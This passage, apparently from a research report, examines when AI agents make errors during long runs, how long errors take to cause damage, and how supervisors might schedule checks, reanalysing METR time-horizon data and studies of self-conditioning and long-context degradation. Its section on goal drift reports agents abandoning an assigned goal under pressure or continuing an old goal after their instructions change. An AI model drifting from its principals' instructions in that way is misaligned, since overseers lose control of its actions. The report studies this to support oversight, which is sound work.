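This estimate probably exaggerates the damage in tasks whose actions are easy to undo. Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable when the agent didn't recover, but a supervisor could still have sent the agent back. At step 8 of the website run, for instance, moving a few files would have been enough to recover. The 15% threshold in the restart experiments has the same limitation, because it describes an agent that continues without help.

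Real checks, however, often miss existing errors. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of runs and asked whether each had already passed the point of no recovery. It recognised 18.2% of the runs that had passed it when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when given the task's requirements. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before that point. The requirements helped most with errors that were invisible without them. For example, recognition rose from 3% to 22% when the agent had ignored a requirement. As with the driver and the mechanic, a better-informed check can find a defect earlier, which lengthens the usable delay.

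The delay also depends on the kind of error. Wang and colleagues found a median of 5 steps for invented facts, 6 for wrong decisions and 8.5 for misread observations, though the last figure comes from only ten runs. The delay differed more between systems, with a median of 18 steps in Magentic-One, whose runs are long, and 5 in CaptainAgent, whose runs are short.

### Errors late in a run

No one appears to have measured whether delays shorten late in a run. The medians above combine errors from all parts of a run, but half of the decisive errors in the command-line data occurred within the first seven steps, so they mainly describe early errors.

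Sorting the existing data by position wouldn't answer the question, because late errors would seem to have shorter delays even if nothing about the agent had changed. Wang and colleagues measure the distance from an error to the final answer or the end of the run, so an error five steps before the end can't have a distance of more than five steps.

A step limit effectively shortens the delay, because an agent with few steps left has little time to recover. In the restart experiments, each continuation had only the steps left from a budget of 100. The experimenters repeated ten runs with the full budget at every restart. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its old position in six runs and moved later in the other four, so part of the measured loss came from the shrinking budget, which wouldn't affect an agent without a step limit.

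The types of error also change. Rahman and colleagues found that more of the mistakes in the last third of a run concern finishing the task, such as checking the work wrongly or declaring it done too early. An agent that wrongly declares its work done may deliver it at the next step, which leaves almost no delay before the damage. A check just before delivery would catch this error, but more frequent checks in the preceding steps wouldn't.

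Engineers who lack delay data ask repair technicians for estimates. In Christer and Waller's survey method, a technician estimates how long ago an inspection could first have found the defect and, if it hasn't yet caused a failure, how much longer the repair could have waited. For agents, the first estimate can come from the log, and restarts from saved states can help with the second. A fair comparison of early and late errors would allow both the same number of steps to cause damage, for instance by counting only damage within ten steps and leaving out errors from the last ten steps of a run. If delays were half as long for late errors as for early ones, the square-root formula would shorten the gaps between late checks by about 29%, even at a constant error rate.

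## Why an agent's error rate can rise during a run

A machine's failure rate rises because its parts wear out. During an agent's run, the language model's context changes, which is the text it reads before each step. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same, so nothing in the model wears out.

As the context grows, the model may lose accuracy because it has more text to take into account, even if that text contains no errors. This is called long-context degradation. The agent's own mistakes also accumulate in the context, and the model is more likely to err when it sees them, which is called self-conditioning. Finally, the original instructions become a small and distant part of the context, and the agent's behaviour may gradually depart from them. This is called drift.

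### First errors and later errors

The hazard in the inspection formulas covers only first errors. Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely after an earlier one, so it can't raise this hazard unless a harmless or corrected error stays in the context.

A rising error rate across many runs can therefore hide a constant hazard. Suppose that the next step goes wrong 1% of the time in a run without errors and 5% of the time in a run that already contains one. Averaged over all runs, the error rate is 1% at step 1, 2.6% at step 50 and 3.5% at step 100, although the hazard never changes. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

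*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* may contain an example of a rising error rate. Mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, which the paper interprets as a rising hazard. But the first error usually came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered, so many steps in the last third belonged to runs that had already gone wrong. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, are also several generations old.

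The distinction affects the schedule. If the hazard rises, checks should become more frequent late in the run. If self-conditioning is the only cause, an error does more damage the longer it goes undetected, which is a reason for shorter intervals from the beginning.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that separates the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs and the sequence of words is the plan, so any failure is a failure to carry out the plan.

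The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason before answering. All except the smallest model of each family were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 turns, for half of the runs to contain an error.

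Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two of them, stayed almost perfectly accurate over long runs. When they had to add given numbers to a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of a changing value while doing something else.

Turn accuracy counts a turn as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. It fell as the runs went on. Since the measure includes turns that follow an error, the fall could come from context length, self-conditioning or both.

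To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format. They set the share of these that were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contains no errors, earlier mistakes can't explain a loss of accuracy since the first turn. This version of the test therefore comes closest to measuring a hazard. The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate than on the first turn, and the smaller ones lost more accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect, so their rate of first errors had hardly risen after 100 turns.

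Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this effect has the same origin as a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Training rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, where reinforcement learning has trained them to write out a chain of reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success on the task rather than a likely continuation. Another is that the experimenters deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The reasoning the experimenters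 inspected never referred to earlier answers.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. Gemma3 models still made more mistakes after a history with errors. This test is harder to interpret because the researchers had to generate the faulty reasoning with a program, since changing only the old answers would have made them contradict the reasoning above them.

### Self-checks, shorter histories and real agent tasks

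Sinha and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first was an instruction to verify the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new addition. This helped Gemma3 models in early turns, but verifying used so much text that the context filled sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while verifying.

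The second remedy was to show the model only its most recent turns. The fewer turns Gemma3-12B was shown, the longer it stayed accurate. This works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the last one, whereas an agent may need an instruction or a result from much earlier. A shorter history contains both less text and fewer errors, so the result doesn't show which of the two changes helped.

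The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks, using published annotations of failed runs. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) resemble self-conditioning, because the agents kept repeating earlier mistakes. But nobody changed the histories to see whether the repetition would stop, and an agent that repeats a mistake because the task is too hard for it would look the same. Sinha and colleagues also say that judging whether a single step is correct is subjective in these tasks.

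Another limit they name is that real agents choose among many possible actions and may have several correct plans. Their measure of task success also gives no credit for correcting a mistake, and their results describe the models of 2025 and might change with different training. All the models they tested for self-conditioning now have more capable successors, and the finding about thinking comes from a single model family.

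### Accuracy falls suddenly in longer tasks

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied task length directly in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* by having models repeat one operation N times within a single answer. The models replaced each letter of a string with the next one, added two N-digit numbers, or multiplied strings of Pauli operators, which are small matrices from quantum mechanics. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

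The data rejected a constant, independent error rate per position on all 19 curves. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for short tasks and then fell steeply, reaching one half at lengths between 7 and 344 positions. Hou and colleagues describe the curves with

share correct = exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1))

Here β₀ is the error rate of a single operation, and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each added position. The fitted values of α lie between 1.003 and 1.10. Other formulas fit about as well, and the Weibull survival curve, with a shape parameter above 1, fit best on 14 of the 19 curves.

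Self-conditioning within an answer can't explain the steep fall, since one error makes the answer wrong and later errors can't lower the score further. But it may have contributed across answers, because the models solved ten problems in each reply and their mistakes on earlier problems were still in context when they worked on later ones.

If the risk at a given position didn't depend on the total length, the curves would describe the hazard within an answer. The hazard would then rise about 1.5-fold on the gentlest curve and about 25-fold on the steepest between the first position and the length at which half the answers fail. These figures are calculated from the fitted formula and are not among the study's findings. But a longer task might also make the first position riskier, for example because the model has more input to read. Hou and colleagues scored only whole answers, so their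 data can't separate these explanations.

When the researchers split the Pauli task into two parts and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro separately for each, the length at which half the answers failed rose from about 80 positions to 136. With three parts, it rose to 155.

Newer models have replaced all five in that study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but they can still fail suddenly. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash on counting identical items. Counting failed at 89, 115 or 352 items, depending on the model. Yet the model that failed at 89 could follow a chain of about 300 references, and the one that failed at 115 carried out 320 steps of a simple state machine with 97% accuracy. The length at which a model fails therefore depends strongly on the operation.

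### Which operations fail late

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) recorded every answer in runs of 400 steps to see which part of a step fails first. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received one record per step. It had to increase a counter by one, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, the model had to report a duplicate instead of processing the record. Its answers, including wrong ones, stayed in the context.

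Serval ran 20 sequences on each of two computers. On the first, the errors were distributed as follows:

| Part of the step | Steps before 200 | Steps after 200 |
|---|---|---|
| First error in recognising duplicates, per step at risk | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| Missed duplicates, 5 or 40 steps after the original | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Missed duplicates, 150 steps after the original | none presented | 20 of 80 |
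| Missed duplicates, 300 steps after the original | none presented | 8 of 80 |
| New codes wrongly reported as duplicates | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |
| Counter errors | 0 | 0 |

The hazard of errors in recognising duplicates rose almost sixfold, but the task had become harder, because some late duplicates referred to records from 150 or 300 steps earlier and the model had many more codes to distinguish. Late in the run, it was no worse at recognising duplicates of recent records. The measured error rates for copying and adding hardly changed, although the data don't rule out a doubling. An agent's run could have the same pattern, with a stable error rate on self-contained steps and a rising one on steps that depend on much earlier results.

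Serval also checked whether self-conditioning could explain the rise, by counting only steps with no earlier error in the run. The rate of errors in recognising duplicates still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one computer and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the other. This is direct evidence of a rising hazard for first errors, but it rests on five late errors on each computer, and Serval chose the analysis after seeing the data. The hazard after step 173 was much lower for larger models than for smaller ones: 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion one and 0.05% for the 32-billion one.

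In another experiment, Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step. The counter, which had never failed before, failed in all 20 runs on both computers. At step 100 the prompt was only 14% longer than without the block, and a shorter block that listed the codes seen so far disrupted the counter even more, so total length can't explain the failures. Agent software often inserts search results or stored notes before a step, so this kind of disruption could occur at any point in a run.

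A persistent error can also be mistaken for self-conditioning. When Serval replaced one counter value with a number that was 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It still added one correctly at each step, so these later steps would have counted as correct under the turn accuracy measure used in the running-sum experiment. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent in a simulated company sent a question to the wrong colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone counting unproductive steps would conclude that the agent had become much less reliable, but a supervisor needed to find only one mistaken belief.

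### Long contexts in agent work

Serval's runs never exceeded 24,401 tokens, the words and word fragments in which models process text. Agent runs on real tasks get much longer. *Contexture* (2026) measured sessions on two benchmarks of long tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA. In the longest tenth of sessions, the context reached at least 100,000 to 228,000 tokens, depending on the setup.

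*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tests models on working through a long input while applying the same kind of operation throughout, such as arithmetic or changes to a table. Across seven models with publicly downloadable weights, performance fell by 62.8% as the context grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. More complex operations reduced performance by 39.9%, and changes of input format reduced it by 36.5%. The models produced output continuously as they worked through the input, so the test measures long writing as well as long reading.

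Simple retrieval tests can miss the accuracy a model loses as its context grows. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B could still find information in a context of 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy at tracking a value through six steps had already fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. The study ran only 30 trials at each length and scored the two tasks differently, so the exact gap between them is uncertain.

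*AgentLongBench* (2026) tested models on long interaction records like those agents produce. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 fell to negligible scores by one million tokens, while leading proprietary models did better. Models usually did worse with a memory system than with the full history, because the memory system left out details the task required.

Longer runs usually involve harder work as well as more text. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), nine models repaired programs in which each repair depended on earlier ones. Most of the growth in context length occurred by the fourth level of dependence, but scores kept falling at deeper levels. Among runs with similar context lengths, those with more levels of dependence also scored lower.

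*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* goes further and attributes the decline to the number of steps instead of context length. When the experimenter shortened the context, success fell faster as tasks grew longer. But the shortened context also left out some of the agent's earlier reasoning, so the test doesn't show that a long context is harmless. A shorter history did help in the running-sum experiment, probably because a running sum needs only the last total from that history.

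### Drift from the goal

Drift can make the hazard rise during a run even if every step is equally reliable. As an illustration, suppose that each step has a 5% chance of adding a small deviation, and that the work is off its goal once it contains three. The hazard of reaching the third deviation is then 0.3% at step 10, 2.4% at step 50 and 3.4% at step 100. Few runs fail early because deviations take time to accumulate.

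Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured drift in simulated stock trading, in an environment that Arike and colleagues created in 2025. Agents had to maximise profit while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. The drift score is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't)/total money

The drift score is 0 if all the money goes toward the goal and 1 if none does. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift.

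The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. The researchers gave them 30 steps of GPT-4o-mini's history and let them continue for another ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Thinking helped less than in the running-sum experiment. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Some of the remaining drift came from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini followed the goal reliably only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

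A model's own history can have the same effect without containing any mistakes. In another test, agents pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters changed the goal in their instructions to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking continued to pursue profit, while Claude with thinking, the GPT models and Gemini switched. The earlier actions had been correct under the original goal, so the models that kept pursuing profit were continuing a pattern rather than repeating errors. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and most experiments used ten runs per condition, so the results are weak evidence about current agents over hundreds of steps.

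*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) covers more varied work, analysing about 7,000 runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and technical tasks. It compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. A tool counted as usual for a task if it appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. Failed runs used a less typical set of tools, but the difference was not statistically detectable until 75% of the way through the run. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual as well.

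Lee concludes that agents drift gradually and that each deviation encourages the next. The late gap between good and bad runs is weaker evidence of gradual drift than it seems, because after two or three calls an agent has used too few tools for the runs to differ much. An unusual tool call isn't necessarily a mistake, and an agent may sometimes meet an obstacle that requires several in a row. To show that one deviation causes another, an experimenter would have to change a single call and rerun everything after it, much as Sinha and colleagues changed past answers.

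Drift also overlaps with long-context degradation. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two forms. In binding drift, the goal is still in the context, but the model loses the connection between the goal and the thing it refers to. This becomes more likely as the distance between them grows. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts, so the agent can drift even if every context is short. Web agents may suffer from binding drift. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a 2025 preprint in which their success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a longer interaction history. The information they needed was still in the context, but the agents lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops.

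Drift may be harder for a supervisor to detect than a wrong calculation. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it develops through actions that each look plausible on their own. A check of only the latest action will often miss it, so the supervisor has to compare all the work so far with the original instructions.

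## Whether agents' failure rates rise or fall as a task goes on

Analysts of the best-known data on long tasks first found a constant hazard and then a falling one, although long contexts, self-conditioning and drift would all make an agent less reliable late in a run. The data come from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. METR runs each agent several times on software tasks that range from looking up a fact to training a classifier, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure. Software engineers, usually about four per task, are timed on the same tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts.

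For each agent, METR fits a curve of success against human time t:

S(t) = 1/[1 + (t/T₅₀)^β]

This is a log-logistic curve. T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the task length in human time at which the agent should succeed in half its runs, and β sets how steeply success falls around it. The curve is based only on final outcomes, so it doesn't show where in a run an agent went wrong. Any claim about hazards has to come from comparing short tasks with long ones.

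### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed reading METR's data as survival curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for a task, its chance of success falls exponentially with that time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

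If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon also determines the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord thought the difference between that ratio, 0.25, and the predicted 0.32 was within the margin of error. He judged that the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two, but he ran no formal test. His explanation for the constant hazard was that a long task consists of many subtasks and that failing any of them fails the whole task.

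Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the curve averages over people of different ability.

### Weibull shapes below 1

Gus Hamilton analysed METR's data in January 2026 and found Weibull shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, he found a shape of about 0.37 for humans. Every model's shape was significantly below 1, which persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). In Ord's reading, agents' shapes cluster around 0.6 and have hardly changed over the years. Newer models have longer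 horizons because their scale parameter has changed, which lowers the hazard by the same proportion throughout the task.

The shape makes a large difference to success rates on tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. For example, a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 84% of 15-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks if the shape were 1. Those rates would be 74% and 20% with a shape of 0.6, and 66% and 31% with the human shape of 0.37. The agent's 99% horizon would be 52 seconds with a shape of 1 and three seconds with a shape of 0.6.

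Ord had doubts about such extremes. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. Claude Opus 4.5 also puzzled him because it had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower Weibull shape parameter would have explained this, but the agent's fitted value was similar to those of other agents, so he suspected noise.

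These hazards are also measured per minute of human time, but scheduling checks requires hazards per agent step, which can have a different shape. For example, if the number of steps grew only with the square root of human time, an agent with a constant error rate per step would appear to have a Weibull shape of 0.5.

### How mixed difficulty imitates a falling hazard

A more basic objection is that error rates may differ between tasks. Suppose half of the tasks have an error rate of 1% per step, the other half have a rate of 10%, and neither rate ever changes.

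| Steps completed | Easy runs still intact | Hard runs still intact | Easy tasks among intact runs | Average error rate of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 72% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 87% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% | 99% | 1.1% |

The average rate falls from 5.5% to 2.2% in 20 steps because the hard tasks fail first and drop out. An analyst who saw only the average would conclude that agents become more reliable as they work. Ord warned of this in a footnote to his 2025 paper but didn't return to it when he accepted that the hazard rate falls.

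*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* assumes constant step error rates, but its projections unintentionally imply a falling hazard. It projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps, 36% at 15, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100, so the hazard falls from about 2.2% per step between steps 8 and 15 to 0.3% between steps 30 and 100. The projection presumably averages over models and tasks with very different error rates, because the paper's mean reliability of 0.61 per step would leave only 2% of runs successful after 8 steps.

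Pooling results across models can even reverse the apparent trend in the hazard. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the average success rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on tasks about four times as long. With a constant hazard, it would have fallen to 34%, so the average suggests a falling hazard. Qwen3 30B alone succeeded on 22.2% of the longer tasks, compared with the 33% expected under a constant hazard, which suggests a rising hazard for that model.

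In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao models the chance of success on a task as exp[−Z(t/s)ᵏ], where Z is the task's difficulty, s is a common time scale, and k is a within-task shape shared by all tasks. The published curve is the average over all values of Z. Zhao proved that a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 can come from any k of 0.6 or more, including values above 1, which mean that the failure rate rises during a task. The fitted shape is therefore only a lower bound on k. In a simulation with a constant hazard inside every task (k = 1), the fitted shape was 0.53.

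The same bound applies to the β of METR's curve, so a β above 1 would imply a rising hazard within tasks. This β is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which puts it almost exactly on the boundary.

The average is still useful to a supervisor who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, because for that supervisor the failure rate does fall among runs that haven't yet failed. But it falls because each passed check makes it more likely that the task is an easy one, and the agent itself may be getting worse even as the rate falls.

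### What a second run of the same task adds

Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two effects because they share its difficulty. In the mixed example, a single 20-step run succeeds 47% of the time. Two runs of the same task both succeed 34% of the time, more than the 22% (0.47²) expected if all tasks were equally hard, because the successes are concentrated on the easy tasks.

A single 40-step run also has a 34% chance of succeeding. If the error rate per step is constant, two 20-step runs carry the same total risk as one 40-step run, and this is true of every task, whatever the mix. If the error rate rises within tasks, the second half of a 40-step run is riskier than a fresh 20-step run, so two 20-step runs are safer than one 40-step run. The chance that both short runs succeed then equals the chance that a single run of fewer than 40 steps succeeds. If the error rate falls within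 tasks, the equivalent single run is longer than 40 steps.

Zhao's formula for the chance P₂ that two runs both succeed is

P₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) t)

If the chance that a run of length t succeeds is exp[−Z(t/s)ᵏ], squaring it gives the chance that two independent runs with the same Z both succeed. Squaring doubles the exponent, as does multiplying t by 2^(1/k), so a single run 2^(1/k) times as long has the same chance of success as the pair. That single run is twice as long as each of the two when k = 1, 1.4 times as long when k = 2 and 3.2 times as long when k = 0.6. An estimate of 1/k below 1 means k is above 1, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a run.

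Telling within-task shapes apart takes a lot of data because the differences in predicted results are small. In one of Zhao's examples, a success curve with β = 0.8 could come from within-task shapes of 0.8, 1 or 2. By the formula, two runs of the same task at the 50% horizon would both succeed in 33%, 36% or 43% of cases, depending on the shape.

Zhao also showed, without assuming the Weibull form, that if the average hazard up to each point never increases, the matching run is at least twice as long. A matching run less than twice as long is therefore evidence against both a constant and a falling hazard, although it doesn't show that the hazard rises everywhere.

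### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when METR ran the same agent on the same task repeatedly, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on how long the task takes a human. Tasks of similar length must therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are for an agent.

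Zhao used this agreement to estimate k from METR's two public releases, which have 170 and 228 tasks. A frontier model here is one with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table gives the number of frontier models whose 95% interval for 1/k lies entirely below 1, which favours a rising hazard.

| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
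| Pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that humans completed against the clock | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | none possible | 0 of 6 |

The second row is the more trustworthy test. Runs that start together may fail together because they share a fault, such as a broken server. Zhao therefore grouped runs into batches separated by gaps of at least an hour and compared only runs from different batches. For GPT-5 in the older release, 1/k was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), which corresponds to a within-task shape of about 3. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the newer release, the estimate was 0.57, but the interval reached 1.05 and so didn't exclude a constant hazard.

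None of the analyses that Zhao treats as formal evidence produced an interval entirely above 1. Zhao describes this as failing to find a falling hazard, which is weaker than finding evidence against one. The two releases share 155 tasks, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The third row weakens the case considerably. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed, no interval in the newer release excluded a constant hazard. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates moved as well. Over all models in that release, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones. Both subsets were closer to a constant hazard than the whole, so part of the apparent rise may come from mixing two kinds of human time. (The three medians cover slightly different sets of models.)

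A different calculation on the same data agrees in direction with the main result. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría, who measured the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time. If the hazard were constant, this horizon would be four times shorter than the ordinary one, but it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which would put k near 1.6.

### The assumptions behind a rising hazard

Zhao states the conditions for these results and says that the data verify none of them:

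- Runs of the same task succeed or fail independently, once the task's difficulty is fixed. Shared faults make runs agree more often, which looks like a rising hazard. Using different batches removes only the faults that end with a batch.
- Difficulty varies in the same way among short and long tasks.
- METR's decision to rerun a task didn't depend on its difficulty in a way that changed with length. In one of Zhao's examples, rerunning hard long tasks more often moves the estimate of 1/k from 1 to 1.14.
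- The mix of task sources doesn't change with length in a way that distorts the comparison. This bias could go in either direction.
- Human times are accurate enough. Random errors in the timing would hide a rising hazard and not create one. But Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timing and used an expert's value.
- METR's log-logistic curve describes single runs correctly.
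- A longer task behaves like a shorter one continued, so that the first 30 minutes of a one-hour task carry the same risk as a 30-minute task.

Nguyen and Fithian give reason to doubt the log-logistic curve. They allowed a nonlinear relation between human time and difficulty, and found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. In Zhao's analysis, leaving out tasks shorter than 8 minutes changed little, and 4 of 5 intervals in the older release and 9 of 10 in the newer one were still below 1. That is reassuring, but the analysis still included tasks of 8 to 30 minutes, which are also in the flat range.

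The last assumption matters most for scheduling, because a supervisor wants to know how the error rate changes during a task. Without it, a shape above 1 means only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people, and an agent's error rate could still be constant within each task.

The flat range is also a problem for a constant hazard. At a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks. If the two are about equally hard for the agent, a 30-minute task can't be a string of 2-minute tasks, each with its own chance of failure.

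*Beyond pass@1* offers more direct evidence. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and for DeepSeek V3 from 2% to 11%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, in which an agent persists with a wrong idea. But the long tasks seem to have been harder from the start, since otherwise the same share of runs would have failed in the first subtask of both.

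Even generated tasks of one type may break the assumption. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, agents had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 7% of runs with chains of 4 links, 13% with 8 and 33% with 16. A survival curve can't rise, so these runs were not the same process stopped at different points, unless chance explains the order. (The published shares are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per length.)

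### Hazards measured step by step

An analyst who records the step at which each run ends doesn't need to compare tasks of different lengths. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applies the standard method to 84,540 runs. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one at the end. Each run contributes one row of data per step until it ends, so the estimate for a late step uses only the runs that got there. The model is

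ln[hᵢ(t)/(1 − hᵢ(t))] = αₜ + Xᵢβ

Here hᵢ(t) is the chance that run i ends at step t, αₜ is the baseline for that step, and Xᵢ represents the run's conditions, such as the agent's model and assigned persona. The coefficients β, which are unrelated to METR's β, measure the effect of each condition.

In the pooled data, 6.2% of agents took the reward at the first step and 17.6% had taken it by the end, so the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step after the first (calculated from those two shares). The pattern varied across models. The hazard was almost flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start. For Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small, failures rose again late in the run.

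Mixing also affects this early spike. The odds of giving in were almost nine times higher for agents told to act as a child than for those told to act as an adult, so the most impatient runs left the sample first. The regression corrects for the conditions the experimenters set, but not for differences they didn't record. Taking a reward is also a choice rather than a mistake, and the models tested are small or several generations old.

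Runs can differ in their risk of failure even when the task type is the same. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measured how long models stayed consistent under adversarial questioning. Conversations with the most accumulated drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, while those with little drift typically lasted almost to the limit of eight. The hazard was 1.9 to 2.7 times higher in the high-drift group, depending on the statistical model. If some runs are more likely to fail from early on, the average hazard falls as they drop out, just as it does when hard tasks drop out.

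Other survival curves have late drops. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), models had to follow instructions that accumulated over dialogues of up to 50 turns. Half of the dialogues had ended by about turn 15 for the best three models and by about turn 10 for the others. The steepest drops came at turns 4–5 and 11–12. With a constant hazard, the drops would shrink steadily as fewer dialogues remained, so the second steep drop suggests that the hazard rose temporarily. The first may be partly due to the stopping rule, because it comes right after the simulated user's patience runs out.

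Hazard rates are harder to estimate from annotated logs of failed runs. Wang and colleagues found that the fault behind a failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Their sample contains no successful runs, which would show how many agents passed the same point safely, so the early median doesn't establish that the hazard falls. Errors also lengthen runs, and Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. An error halfway through the intended work would then appear about one eighth of the way through the recorded run.

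Counting every mistake by position has the opposite problem, because later mistakes far outnumber first ones. Only 16% of the 6,967 mistakes that Rahman and colleagues recorded were first mistakes. Wrong actions also made up a smaller share of first mistakes (24%) than of all mistakes (45%).

The clearest evidence that first errors become more likely at later steps still comes from controlled tasks, such as Serval's test of recognising duplicates, where the work itself became harder as records accumulated. For agents on ordinary long tasks, nobody seems to have published a hazard curve that separates first errors from later ones and compares early and late steps within the same task.

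### An experiment that would decide the matter

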